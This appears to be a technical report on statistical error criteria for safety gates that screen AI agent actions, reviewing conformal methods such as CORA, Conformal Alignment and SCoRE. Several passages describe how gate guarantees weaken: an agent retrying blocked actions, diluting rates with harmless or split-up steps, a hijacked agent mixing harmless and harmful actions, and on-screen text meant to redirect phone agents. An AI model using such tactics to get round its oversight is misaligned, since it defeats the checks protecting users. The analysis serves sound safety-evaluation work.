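# Choosing between family-wise error, false discovery rate and per-action error for AI agent safety gates

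## What a safety gate decides and how its errors can be counted

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails, editing files, moving money or steering a robot arm. A safety gate checks a proposed action before it takes effect and either releases it, which lets it run, or holds it, which stops it or sends it to a person. The gate can make two kinds of error. An unsafe release lets a harmful action run, and a false alarm holds a harmless one, which takes up time and attention.

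An agent may propose hundreds of actions in a day, so a gate has no single error rate until its designer chooses how to count errors. The designer may limit the number of unsafe releases per proposed action, the share of released actions that are unsafe, the chance of even one unsafe release in a day, or the total number of unsafe releases. The same decisions can look excellent by one of these measures and poor by another. Statisticians have compared such measures since the early 1950s, because scientists who test many hypotheses at once have the same problem.

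Most published gates check each candidate action and either allow or block it. In *LEASH* (2026), a design for robots controlled by an AI planner, a model gives each candidate action a safety score between 0 and 1. The gate allows the action if the score exceeds a threshold and blocks it otherwise. If the action is blocked, the planner must choose another or end the task. The gate in *OSGuard* (2026), which is for agents that operate a computer, uses the user's instruction and the current state of the screen to classify the candidate action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. It blocks actions in the last two categories, and the agent then gets a short explanation and proposes a revised action.

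A designer needs error rates only for rules that depend on fallible judgement. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant with access to email and payments that must obey three rules: never email personal data to an unapproved recipient, never send one recipient more than a fixed sum in a day, and send nothing once the user has revoked access. Software can enforce the payment cap exactly with a running total, and the revocation exactly with a flag. The first rule needs error rates because a fallible judge must decide whether an email contains personal data.

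### Each proposal as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the tester rejects only if there is evidence against it. In research, the null is usually that a treatment has no effect. The researcher computes a p-value, which Frane (2015), in *Planned Hypothesis Tests Are Not Necessarily Exempt From Multiplicity Adjustment*, describes as roughly the probability that an effect at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if the null were true. The researcher rejects the null if the p-value falls below a level α fixed in advance, often 0.05. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and keeping a false null is a type II error.

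In this report, the null hypothesis for a safety gate is always "this action is unsafe". Rejecting the null releases the action, so a false rejection releases an unsafe action. The gate holds back any action that has no evidence in its favour. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses the same set-up to decide which outputs of an AI model a hospital or a website can use without further checks. Its null hypothesis is that an output falls short of a quality standard, and a type I error is selecting such an output.

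They also show how to get a p-value from a score. The ingredients are calibration data, meaning past actions with known outcomes, and a model that scores how safe an action looks. With $n$ past actions, of which $k$ were unsafe and yet scored at least as high as the new one,

$$p = \frac{1+k}{n+1}.$$

Suppose a gate has 999 past actions, 20 of them unsafe, and only one of those 20 scored at least as high as the new action. Then $p = 2/1000 = 0.002$. The guarantee assumes that the past actions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Under this assumption, for any level $t$, the probability that the new action is unsafe and gets a p-value of $t$ or less is at most $t$.

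That differs a little from the textbook guarantee, which assumes the null is true and limits the probability of rejecting it. Here, whether the next proposal is unsafe is itself random, so the null may or may not be true, and the bound applies to the probability that the proposal is both unsafe and released. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses the same kind of p-value to decide who should receive a treatment. Its null is that the person would be worse off with the treatment than without it. Treating only those with $p \le \alpha$ keeps the probability of harming the next person at or below $\alpha$, so the expected number harmed among $m$ people is at most $m\alpha$.

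The joint guarantee can be very easy to meet. Jin and Egami point out that treating people at random with probability α would satisfy it. The problem is worse when unsafe actions are rare. If 2% of proposals are unsafe, a gate that releases everything has a joint error of 2% and meets any looser target. The formula gives the same result in the example, where $p$ can never exceed 21/1000, so every action goes through at α = 0.05.

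Dividing by the unsafe past actions alone gives a standard p-value, here $(1+1)/(20+1)$, or about 0.095. A gate that thresholds this value limits the share of unsafe proposals that it releases. Ray's certificate provides this kind of limit, assuming that past unsafe actions are exchangeable with future unsafe proposals. Ray also warns that the certified rule may block everything. With 20 unsafe examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or nearly 5%, so a designer who asked for a 1% limit would get a gate that blocks every action.

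Many authors label the errors the other way round. Engineers who monitor a process take "nothing is wrong" as the null, so a rejection raises an alarm and a type I error is a false alarm. *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2017) follows this convention, and Ray likewise writes α for the false-alarm rate and β for the miss rate. The convention is valid, but it changes what an error rate means. Under it, a false discovery rate of 5% means that about 5% of the held actions were safe, and it puts no limit on unsafe releases.

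"Unsafe" is the preferable null because the standard criteria count only type I errors. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (Rosenblatt, 2013) describes a surgeon who orders a scan to mark the speech regions near a brain tumour before removing it. If the scan fails to mark part of such a region, the patient may lose the ability to speak. That failure is a type II error, which none of the usual criteria limits. A gate's designer can avoid this problem by choosing the null so that the harmful mistake is a type I error.

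### One thousand proposals

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a day and 20 of them are unsafe. The table uses the letters from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), as does most later work on the subject.

| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (null true) | 18 (U) | 2 (V) | 20 |
| Safe (null false) | 80 (T) | 900 (S) | 980 |
| Total | 98 | 902 (R) | 1,000 (m) |

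Two unsafe releases in 1,000 proposals give a per-action error of 0.2%. The gate missed 2 of the 20 unsafe proposals, a miss rate of 10%, and the unsafe share of its 902 released actions was about 0.22%. Of the 98 actions it held, 80 were safe, so 82% of the holds were false alarms. If the gate is judged by whether it made any error that day, the day counts as a failure.

The 82% mostly reflects how rare unsafe proposals are. The gate held 80 of 980 safe actions, about 8%, and those 80 outnumber the 18 justified holds. The per-action error (0.2%) and the unsafe share of released actions (0.22%) are close because this gate releases nine proposals in ten. Had it released only 10 actions, 2 of them unsafe, the per-action error would still be 0.2%, but the unsafe share would be 20%.

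The row totals also depend on the gate, because an agent usually tries something else after the gate blocks an action. If each attempt at the same unsafe action had an independent 10% chance of release, an agent that tried five times would have a 41% chance of getting it released at least once. Ray shows more generally that error rates measured on recorded actions need not hold once the gate's decisions change what the agent proposes next.

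### Four criteria and their order

The table describes one day. A criterion is an average over many days like it, or over many runs (a run is one complete attempt at a task), and the set of decisions over which one counts errors together is called a family. For a family of $m$ proposals, with $R$ releases of which $V$ are unsafe, the four criteria are:

- per-action error rate: $E[V]/m$, which statisticians call the per-comparison error rate;
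- false discovery rate (FDR): $E[V/\max(R,1)]$, where the maximum only serves to make the ratio zero when the gate releases nothing;
- family-wise error rate (FWER): $P(V \ge 1)$;
- expected number of errors: $E[V]$, which statisticians call the per-family error rate.

They always rise in that order. For any single family, whatever the gate did,

$$\frac{V}{m} \;\le\; \frac{V}{\max(R,1)} \;\le\; \mathbf{1}\{V \ge 1\} \;\le\; V,$$

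where $\mathbf{1}\{V \ge 1\}$ equals 1 if there was at least one unsafe release and 0 otherwise. On the left, the gate cannot release more actions than the agent proposes, so $\max(R,1)$ is at most $m$. In the middle, both sides are zero when $V = 0$; when $V$ is at least 1, the unsafe releases are a part of all releases, so the ratio is at most 1. On the right, $V$ is a whole number. Averaging over families preserves all three inequalities, and the averages are the four criteria.

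So a guarantee on one criterion also holds for those before it in the list. A gate whose expected number of unsafe releases is at most 0.05 also has a FWER, an FDR and a per-action rate of at most 0.05. The Bonferroni correction provides such a guarantee by testing each of the $m$ hypotheses at level α/m. A guarantee on an earlier criterion does not carry over to the later ones. If each of the 20 unsafe proposals in the table has an independent 10% chance of release, the per-action rate is 0.2% and the FDR is about 0.22%, but the FWER is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, and the expected number of unsafe releases is 2.

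FDR and FWER are equal when every null is true, a case Benjamini and Hochberg single out. For a gate, this means that every proposal is unsafe, as might happen if an attacker had taken over the agent. Then $V = R$, so the ratio $V/\max(R,1)$ is 1 whenever the gate releases anything and 0 otherwise, which is the same as $\mathbf{1}\{V \ge 1\}$. A gate with an FDR of 5% would therefore release something in at most 5% of such families. This protection is limited because calibration data from ordinary runs are unlikely to be exchangeable with a hijacked agent's proposals. It also weakens when the attacker mixes harmless actions with harmful ones, since the gap between the two criteria widens as the number of safe releases grows.

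### Where the criteria come from

The statistician John Tukey set out the problem in a 1953 manuscript, "The Problem of Multiple Comparisons". He did not formally publish it at the time, but Benjamini and Braun (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons*, recount that mimeographed copies circulated on request and that it shaped the field for the next 35 years. In one of its examples, a researcher runs 250 independent tests at the 0.05 level. Even if there is nothing to find, 12.5 of them will be significant on average, so 18 significant results are only weak evidence of a real effect. Frane credits the manuscript with both the expected number of errors per family and the probability of at least one. Tukey thought the practical difference between the two was usually small but that they should be kept distinct.

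In 1959 the psychologist Thomas Ryan proposed an "experimentwise" rate, the probability of at least one error anywhere in an experiment, and noted that one experiment can contain several families, each with its own rate. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate (FDR) and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in 1995 because researchers found FWER control too strict and often ignored the problem of multiple comparisons. They reanalysed a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons in one family. Holding the FWER to 5% with the Bonferroni correction left three significant differences. Holding the FDR to 5% added a fourth, the difference in deaths.

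Tukey insisted that everything depends on the choice of family, and a gate's family can be defined in many ways. If the 1,000 proposals came from 50 runs of 20 each, the expected number of unsafe releases per run is 0.04, so the FWER per run is at most 4% on average. The same gate has a FWER of 88% per day, and a developer can truthfully report either figure.

FDR is less sensitive to where one draws the line. Rosenblatt quotes an approximation by Yekutieli that holds in some cases: if every family separately has an FDR of α, the FDR over all of them together is close to

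$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\text{discoveries} + \text{families}}{\text{discoveries} + 1}.$$

The multiplier is 1.05 for 902 releases over 50 runs, which is too small to matter much, but it is 1.96 for 50 runs that release one action each. The approximation is only a rough guide for agents at best, because it comes from genetics and brain imaging, where earlier results don't change the next hypothesis.

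### What each criterion assumes about harm

Rosenblatt observes that each of these criteria is the average of some loss, and that they differ only in the loss. Choosing one therefore means making a claim about how harm grows with the number of errors. The table below gives the four losses and their averages for two gates. Each gate faces 20 unsafe proposals and releases 900 safe actions a day. One has an independent 10% chance of letting each unsafe proposal through. The other has a blind spot. On one day in ten, all 20 unsafe proposals exploit it and get through, and on the other days none do.

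| Criterion | Loss for one family | Independent mistakes | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action error rate | V/m | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| False discovery rate | V/max(R,1) | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Family-wise error rate | 1 if V ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 88% | 10% |
| Expected number | V | 2 | 2 |

The gate with the blind spot is almost nine times better by FWER, but the two gates are tied by the other criteria. Tukey's remark that the difference is usually small applies to tests that fail rarely and roughly independently, which may not be true of many copies of one agent behind one gate.

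The right verdict depends on the harm. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) recommends the expected number of errors when the aim is to have as few as possible, and FWER when further errors matter less once one has occurred. The expected number suits mistaken payments, because each one adds its own cost. A leaked password is closer to the FWER case, because a second leak of the same password adds little harm. Neither measure suits the deletion of backups, where losing one of three copies is an inconvenience but losing all three destroys the data. None of the four losses grows faster than in proportion to V, so none can weight the third deletion more heavily than the first.

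FDR rests on the strongest assumption of the four. Benjamini and Hochberg justify FDR by saying that the loss from false rejections is "inversely related to the number of hypotheses rejected". This is plausible for their own examples, such as screening chemicals for drug development, where a few false leads among many good ones waste a little laboratory time, and for an agent that labels and sorts documents, where two wrong labels in 900 hardly matter. But the assumption is false for actions like deleting a customer's database, which does just as much damage if the agent also opened 900 files that morning, so the customer learns very little from a low FDR.

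The same division means that FDR and the per-action rate can be diluted. Rosenblatt notes that a brain researcher can lower the per-comparison rate by testing the air around the patient's head as well, and can lower the FDR by adding null hypotheses that are obviously false. Frane makes a similar point about "ringers", tests that are sure to come out significant and so make it easier for weaker ones to pass. For a gate, an obviously false null is an obviously safe action. If the agent in the example opened another 1,000 harmless files, the per-action rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.1% and the unsafe share of releases from 0.22% to about 0.11%. An agent can also dilute these rates without trying to cheat, by splitting the same task into smaller steps.

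A crude unsafe proposal that any gate would stop is the equivalent of the air around the head. Adding 1,000 such proposals, all held, would also halve the per-action rate. It would cut the miss rate from 10% to about 0.2% and leave the unsafe share of releases unchanged. In both cases there are still two unsafe releases, and each adds one to V whether it misfiled an email or wiped a disk. A per-action rate therefore means little unless its author says what counts as one action and what mix of actions the agent proposed.

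## A phone assistant that limits harm per proposed action

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that operate a phone, and the gate limits the per-action error rate. Each tap, swipe or piece of typed text counts as one action. The agent proposes its next action based on a screenshot and, if the phone provides one, a list of the buttons and fields on the screen. A second model, the Guardian, scores the risk of that action from 0 to 1. The score has to depend on the action as well as the screen, because a "Cancel" button can sit next to a "Confirm Transfer" button. The action runs if its score is at or below a threshold τ.

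If the score is above τ, the action goes to a third model, the Diagnostician, which writes a short explanation and picks one of three responses: abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. For example, when an agent was about to press a one-tap purchase button in an app store, CORA asked the user first. Both models receive the user's original request in a separate field and treat any text on the screen as evidence, so a pop-up should not be able to change the task. The gate adds only 0.9 seconds to an average step (21.4 seconds with CORA, 20.5 without), though a step that goes to the Diagnostician takes about 34 seconds.

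### How CORA sets the threshold

The designer chooses a limit α, such as 1%, and collects $n$ past actions, each with a risk score and a label that says whether it was harmful. Let $H(\tau)$ be the number of harmful past actions with scores at or below τ, which the gate would have run. CORA uses the largest τ for which

$$\frac{H(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 past actions and α = 1%, $H(\tau)$ can be at most 9. This is the previous section's rule, in different notation, that an action runs if its p-value is at most α. Feng and colleagues take the rule from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which proves it for any bounded loss that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious.

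The proof compares τ with τ*, a threshold the designer could compute only if they also knew the score and label of the next action. τ* is the largest threshold at which harmful executions make up at most α of all $n+1$ actions. It depends only on which actions are in the set, not on their order. If the actions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so the probability that it is harmful and runs under τ* is at most α.

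The real designer does not know the next action, so the rule adds 1 to the count, as if that action were harmful and would run. The count is therefore never too low, so τ is never above τ*. Any harmful action that runs under τ would also run under τ*, so the probability under τ is also at most α.

Feng and colleagues do not use τ* in their proof. They show that the average loss over all $n+1$ actions is at most α at the chosen threshold, and then assume that the new action's expected loss equals that average. The two can differ because they tuned the threshold on the other $n$ actions. The longer argument fills this gap, so their conclusion holds.

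The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a phone maker would probably calibrate once and ship the same threshold to everyone. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how much the results can vary between calibrations. They calibrated a program that marks polyps in images of the gut to miss at most 10% of the polyp's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, nearly half of the splits exceeded 10%.

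Exchangeability is also doubtful on a phone, because steps in the same run resemble each other and new users have different apps. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a run on the same side of the split between calibration and test data. They can give more weight to past actions from apps that are common in the new setting, but they do not claim that this restores the exact guarantee.

### The smallest limit the data can support

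Even if no harmful past action would have run, the left side of the rule is still $1/(n+1)$. If α is smaller than this, no threshold qualifies. Feng and colleagues do not say what CORA does in that case, but Angelopoulos and colleagues fall back on the most cautious setting, which for a gate means holding every action. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids the problem by assuming that $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$ is positive, which is equivalent to $\alpha > 1/(n+1)$.

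A limit of 1% therefore needs at least 99 past actions, a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999, and a limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999. With exactly 99 past actions and a 1% limit, the threshold must be low enough to stop every harmful action in the calibration data.

A more refined rule would not help much. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) construct rules that are less cautious than the standard one and keep the same guarantee. But they also prove a limit on any rule with this guarantee that uses no randomness and ignores the order of the data. If each of any $n+1$ actions is treated in turn as the new action, with the other $n$ as calibration data, the losses must add up to at most $(n+1)\alpha$.

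For a gate, each loss is 0 or 1, so the total loss is a whole number. If $(n+1)\alpha$ is below 1, the total must be 0 for every possible set of actions. The gate could then never run a harmful action, whatever its score. A fallible Guardian might give a harmful action any score, so the gate could not run anything. Randomizing the gate's decisions, as in the random treatment rule that Jin and Egami describe, avoids this only in theory.

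### Harm per proposal and harm per execution

The proof limits the probability that a proposed action is harmful *and* runs. But Feng and colleagues tell users that setting α to 1% keeps the harmful share of autonomous actions at or below 1% on average. The proof does not support this stronger claim.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and α is 1%. The guarantee allows 10 harmful executions on average. If all 1,000 actions run, 1% of the executions are harmful. If only 200 run, the same 10 make up 5%. In general, if a fraction $q$ of proposals run, the guarantee for executions is only

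$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{executed}) \le \frac{\alpha}{q}.$$

The difference was small in Feng and colleagues' calibration tests, which used 1,075 actions and a 5% target. CORA executed 967 of the actions (89.95%), and 26 of those were harmful. That is 2.42% of all 1,075 actions and 2.7% of the executed ones. The difference matters most for agents that do risky work, where a gate would hold most proposals.

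The same tests show a drawback of aiming for a fixed limit on harm per proposal. With the threshold set by hand at 0.9, the gate ran 957 actions, 20 of them harmful. The calibrated threshold of 0.952 let through ten more actions, six of them harmful. Few users would want those ten actions to run, but the rule always selects the largest threshold that keeps harm within the limit.

The limit also applies only to actions the Guardian releases. In a separate test of the Diagnostician, with the same threshold and number of actions, harmful executions rose to 5.67% of proposals, above the 5% target, and the share of actions that ran rose to 93.30%. Feng and colleagues do not explain the rise. The Diagnostician probably let some rejected actions run. If both tests used the same 1,075 actions, 35 of the 36 additional executions were harmful.

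CORA's rule would not work if applied directly to the share of executions that are harmful. Suppose that of ten proposals, the one with the lowest risk score is harmful and the other nine are safe. A threshold that admits only the first gives a harmful share of 100%, while one that admits all ten gives 10%. The more permissive gate has the lower share, so the last step of the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can behave this way, the rule's true risk can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

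Other methods can handle such losses under extra assumptions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. First, a monotone loss makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning that adding or removing one data point hardly matters. Second, stability is enough to control the risk. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) assume this kind of stability. They accept a setting only if it and every more cautious setting pass the test, and use this method to limit the share of false claims in a model's answers to medical questions.

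Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, prove both kinds of bound for one system. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round the system looks up similar past debates and computes a cautious lower estimate of the probability that the current answer is right. It acts on the answer if the estimate is at least $1-\alpha$, and otherwise it continues the debate or, after the last round, passes the question to a person. Two further terms allow for error: δ is the probability that the estimates are too high, and ε is the information lost by summarising a debate in a few numbers. The bounds are

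$$P(\text{act and wrong}) \le \alpha + \varepsilon + \delta, \qquad P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{act}) \le \alpha + \varepsilon + \frac{\delta}{q},$$

where $q$ is now the probability that the system acts. Only δ is divided by $q$. When the estimates are valid, every answer the system acts on has an error probability of at most α + ε, however rarely it acts. CORA has no such bound for individual actions, so its whole α must be divided.

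This makes a large difference on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. The system acted on 27.9% of the questions. It acted wrongly on 3.2% of all questions, but on 11.1% of those it acted on. The budget for wrong actions was 31%, with δ = 3% and ε = 2%, so the second bound is about 39%. Dividing the whole budget by 27.9% would give 111%, which is too high to limit anything. The tighter bound depends on assumptions about how similar debates behave, and Wang and colleagues set ε by hand.

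They also ran conformal risk control, the method behind CORA, on the same questions. It acted on every question because doing so gave an error rate of 25.6%, which was within the 31% budget.

### Results on Phone-Harm

Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps and 150 benign ones. In a third of the harmful tasks the user asks for something harmful, in a third on-screen text is meant to redirect the agent, and in a third the agent is liable to make a mistake, such as choosing the wrong recipient. People wrote the tasks and labelled the steps. At test time a language model judges whether each step is harmful. For two of the three kinds of task, it is told to answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient, so the harm rates may be too low.

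The names of the measures are misleading. The paper's appendix defines "goal achievement" as the share of steps that ran, which does not measure whether the agent finished its task. It defines "over-intervention" as the share of steps sent to the Diagnostician, including those that should have been sent there. The table uses these definitions and compares CORA with the phone agent AutoGLM running without a gate.

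| | AutoGLM, harmful tasks | CORA, harmful tasks | AutoGLM, all tasks | CORA, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful executions per step | 3.58% | 4.37% | 1.79% | 2.19% |
| Harmful executions per executed step | 6.42% | 5.34% | 2.48% | 2.44% |
| Steps that ran ("goal achievement") | 44.44% | 79.80% | 72.22% | 89.69% |

CORA's guarantee limits harmful executions per step, but on the harmful tasks CORA has 44 per 1,000 steps, more than the 36 for AutoGLM, the unguarded agent. CORA does better per executed step, which the guarantee does not cover, with 53 harmful executions per 1,000 against AutoGLM's 64. AutoGLM would also have met a 5% limit per proposal on these tasks without a gate.

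The comparison is questionable, though. An agent without a gate should run every step it proposes, so it is unclear what AutoGLM's 44.44% measures. The main text describes goal achievement as the task-level correctness of interventions, which does not match the appendix. For the GPT-5 agent and a keyword filter, the reported harm per executed step on harmful tasks is lower than the harm per step, which is impossible under the appendix definitions because executed steps cannot outnumber all steps.

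The drop in CORA's harm rate from 4.37% to 2.19% also doesn't show any improvement. Feng and colleagues gave the harmful and benign tasks equal weight, and the benign tasks contain no harmful steps, so every agent's rate halves. AutoGLM's falls from 3.58% to 1.79%. The harmless phone tasks dilute the rate just as the air around a patient's head does in Rosenblatt's example.

The false-alarm results depend heavily on the test. CORA sent 19.23% of steps to the Diagnostician on harmful tasks and 0.42% on benign ones. Only the second figure is a false-alarm rate, because every step in a benign task is safe, and it is very low. But on MobileRisk, another group's benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones. The only evidence on task completion comes from 20 everyday tasks in AndroidWorld, a test of general ability. AutoGLM completed 8 with CORA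 and 6 without, a difference too small to mean much.

None of the Phone-Harm results tests the guarantee, which applies only to actions exchangeable with the calibration data. Feng and colleagues deliberately kept the benchmark separate from their training and calibration data because they sensibly wanted to test how CORA handles unfamiliar tasks.

### Whether the number of actions should matter

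CORA's threshold is the same whether a user's agent proposes ten actions a day or a thousand. A serious argument supports this. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, considers a researcher who tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, each at the 5% level, and finds one only for biology. The researcher's claim is about biology alone, and the error rate of that test is 5%. If no differences exist, the probability of at least one false positive across three independent tests is 14.3%, but only the claim that at least one of the three subjects shows a difference needs a stricter level.

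Rubin says this is true even for millions of tests, as long as the researcher draws a separate conclusion from each. He cites about two dozen works in support, including two of his own from 2021, a 1990 paper by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, and Tukey's 1953 manuscript. For a gate, the argument would be that the number of other taps the agent makes that day does not affect whether one tap sends money to the wrong person. The probability of at least one error during the day does not help a user decide whether to trust that tap.

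A researcher who runs many tests can treat the false positives as errors in separate claims, but the harm from a phone assistant's taps all falls on the same user. That user needs to know the total harm as well as the risk of each tap.

Both positions are consistent with the mathematics, and the choice between them depends on whether the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. Suppose each safe action brings a benefit $b$ and each harmful one does harm $c$, whatever else happens that day. An action that is harmful with probability $r$ is then worth running when $rc < (1-r)b$. This condition does not depend on the number of other actions, so Rubin's argument applies to the gate. The argument fails if the account can cover one wrong transfer but not five, or if the owner wants a ceiling on the day's losses.

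Keeping the expected number of harmful executions low over many proposals requires a lot of calibration data. At CORA's speed, 1,000 proposals take about six hours, and with α = 1% the guarantee allows an expected ten harmful executions in that time. Reducing that number to 0.05 requires a limit of 0.005% per proposal (0.05 divided by 1,000) and at least 19,999 calibration actions. The 1,075 actions in Feng and colleagues' tests cannot support a limit below 0.093%, which still allows about one harmful execution per 1,000 proposals.

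## Releasing outputs in batches and limiting the bad share

A phone assistant must decide about each tap before making the next one. A hospital that uses an AI model to draft radiology reports can instead collect a few hundred drafts and then choose which ones doctors may use without a radiologist's review. The doctors see only the released reports, so they want to know what share of those are wrong. Controlling FDR limits the average of that share over batches, but CORA's limit on harm per proposal can hold even if most of the released reports are wrong.

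### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets its threshold using the p-values in the batch. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and releases the $k$ outputs with the smallest p-values. The table applies it to ten draft reports with α = 10%. As before, the null hypothesis is that the report is bad.

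| Rank k | p-value | Limit αk/m | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.075 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.10 | no |

The fifth report is the highest-ranked one with a p-value within its limit, so the procedure releases the first five reports, including the fourth, whose p-value is above its own limit. The Bonferroni correction, which tests every report at 0.01, would release two. A rule like CORA's, which releases every report with a p-value of 0.1 or less, would release six.

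The limits come from an estimate of the bad share. The probability that a report is bad and has a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 0.05, so we expect at most 0.5 such reports among ten. Five reports have p-values that low, so the estimated bad share is 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. The procedure picks the largest threshold at which this estimate is at most α.

The decision about one report therefore depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose the hospital adds ten easy scans whose reports all have p-values of 0.001, bringing the batch to 20 reports. The report with a p-value of 0.075 moves from 6th place to 16th, where the limit is 0.08, so the procedure now releases it even though the report itself hasn't changed. Frane's term for such additions is "ringers".

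### Conformal Alignment

Gui and colleagues apply this procedure to the outputs of AI models. They build on conformal selection, a method that Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2023 and that researchers have since used to shortlist drug candidates. The designer splits a set of reference outputs of known quality in two, using one part to train a small predictor of whether an output is good and the other as calibration data for the p-values.

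The FDR is at most α if each new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs, given the rest of the batch. The p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration data, but the proof allows for this. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, though the gate will then release fewer good outputs.

Gui and colleagues first tested the method on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with two language models that are now old. They counted an answer as good if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The predictor used features such as how well 20 answers to the same question agreed. Over 500 repetitions with batches of 500 questions, the average bad share stayed within every limit they tried.

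The number of releases depended on the model. OPT-13B got about half the questions wrong, and at a 5% limit the gate released almost none of its answers. LLaMA-2-13B-chat got no more than about a quarter wrong, and the gate released up to half of its good answers at the same limit. Gui and colleagues also tried releasing an answer if the model gave it at least a 95% probability of being right. This exceeded the 5% limit and still released fewer of the good answers than the gate did.

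For the radiology test, the program CheXbert reduced each report to 14 yes-or-no findings, and a draft counted as good if at least 12 matched those in the radiologist's report. The average bad share again stayed within the limit, but the gate released a smaller fraction of the good drafts than of the good answers in the trivia test. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's assessment can differ from a human expert's.

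The definition of "good" matters even more. An FDR of 1% here means that, on average, 1% of released reports have three or more wrong findings. A report with two wrong findings counts as good, even if one of them is a missed collapsed lung.

Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred reference outputs are enough, which is true for a gate that releases many outputs. With 500 reference outputs, their usual split leaves 150 for calibration, so no p-value can be below 1/151. For a batch of 500 and a 5% limit, the procedure can release $k$ outputs only if $1/151 \le 0.05k/500$, so it must release at least 67 or none. At a 1% limit, the minimum rises to 332. A gate that should release only a handful of outputs from a large batch needs far more calibration data.

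### SCoRE and graded losses

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend conformal selection to errors of different sizes. They call their method SCoRE. Each output has a loss $L$ between 0 and 1, which for a radiology report might be a weighted count of missed and invented findings. Let $\psi$ be 1 if the gate releases the output and 0 if it holds it. SCoRE can limit either of two averages:

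$$\text{MDR} = E[L\psi], \qquad \text{SDR} = E\left[\frac{\sum_j L_j\psi_j}{\max(1, \sum_j \psi_j)}\right].$$

The marginal deployment risk (MDR) is the expected loss per proposed output, counting a held output as zero loss. The selective deployment risk (SDR) is the expected loss per released output in a batch. If every loss is 0 or 1, the MDR is the per-action error rate and the SDR is the FDR.

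SCoRE uses e-values because controlling a graded loss requires a limit on its average, while a p-value limits a probability, which suits yes-or-no errors. In ordinary hypothesis testing, an e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the null at fair odds. If the null is true, the payout can reach 20 or more at most 5% of the time, so an e-value of 20 is at least as strong as a p-value of 0.05.

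Bai and Jin require that $E[L \cdot e] \le 1$, where $L$ is the output's loss and $e$ is its e-value, because a graded loss has no null hypothesis that is simply true or false. Such an e-value can be large on average only where the loss tends to be small.

The gate can then limit the MDR by releasing an output only when $e \ge 1/\alpha$. For every released output, $\alpha e$ is at least 1, so $L\psi \le \alpha L e$. Averaging both sides gives an MDR of at most α.

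For the SDR, the gate uses a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. It finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ of the $m$ outputs have $e \ge m/(\alpha k)$, and releases those outputs. With ten outputs and α = 10%, five can go out together if each has an e-value of at least 20, but one on its own would need 100. Every released output satisfies $1 \le e\alpha k/m$, so the average loss of the $k$ released outputs is at most

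$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{released}} L_j \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m L_j e_j.$$

The right-hand side averages at most α. The argument never uses independence, so the e-values may depend on each other in any way.

To build an e-value, Bai and Jin take the $n$ past outputs and the new one and pick a cut-off on predicted risk that doesn't depend on their order. They add up the losses of all the outputs below the cut-off and compute the new output's share of that total. Under exchangeability every output has the same expected share, so the new output's is at most $1/(n+1)$. Multiplying the share by $n+1$ gives a number that averages at most 1, and dividing that by $L$ gives the e-value.

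The new output's loss is unknown, so SCoRE uses the smallest e-value that any possible loss would give. For the MDR, this gives CORA's rule, with graded losses in place of the count of harmful actions. With 199 past outputs and a 1% limit, the gate releases a new output if the past outputs that looked at least as safe had a total loss of 1 or less.

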